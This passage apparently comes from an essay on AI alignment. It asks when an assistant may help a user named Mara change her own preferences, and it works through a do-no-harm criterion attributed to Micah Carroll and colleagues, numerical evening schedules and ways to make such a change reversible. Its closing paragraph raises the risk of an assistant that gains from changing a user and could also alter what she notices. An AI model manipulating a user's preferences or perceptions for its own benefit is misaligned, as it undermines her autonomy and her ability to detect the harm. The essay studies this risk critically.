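A request to become more unified isn't enough by itself, since the user of the productivity assistant made one. Mara might ask at her desk for help to stop wanting company. The assistant should ask her again in the middle of a good dinner, and not go ahead if she has changed her mind. A smoker who wants to lose her craving both when she feels it and when she doesn't has a much better claim to help.

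A ban on silencing any part can be too strict. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a criterion from Micah Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose we apply it to Mara's parts, using the earlier scores for the book, dinner and bed (10, 0 and 5 for ambition; 3, 10 and 0 for companionship; 0, 4 and 10 for rest). If the assistant does nothing, her usual month gives ambition 150 points, companionship 156 and rest 108. Any other division of the thirty evenings leaves at least one part worse off, so the assistant couldn't suggest any change.

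It could still suggest a new kind of evening. Suppose a friend who also writes comes over to work beside Mara and goes home at ten, and the evening scores 7 for ambition, 8 for companionship and 3 for rest. If two such evenings replace one evening alone with the book and one dinner, the combined score rises from 10 to 14 for ambition, from 13 to 16 for companionship and from 4 to 6 for rest. An assistant should look for options like this before it considers changing what Mara wants.

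Mara can cancel an arrangement in her calendar whenever she likes, but a change in what she cares about is harder to undo. If she stops caring about her friends, she can still start seeing them again, but she no longer has a reason to. She should therefore plan how to reverse such a change before she makes it, perhaps by agreeing that after two months she will go back to her old routine for two weeks and compare it with the new one.

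The condition that the AI gains nothing is the hardest to verify, because developers don't always know what their training has rewarded. They could at least judge an assistant partly by the wishes a person recorded before it began helping her, so that it isn't rewarded for replacing them. The assistant would also get no credit for changes she welcomes, but that seems an acceptable drawback. The other three conditions rely on Mara to notice when something is wrong, and an assistant that benefits from changing her could also change what she notices.
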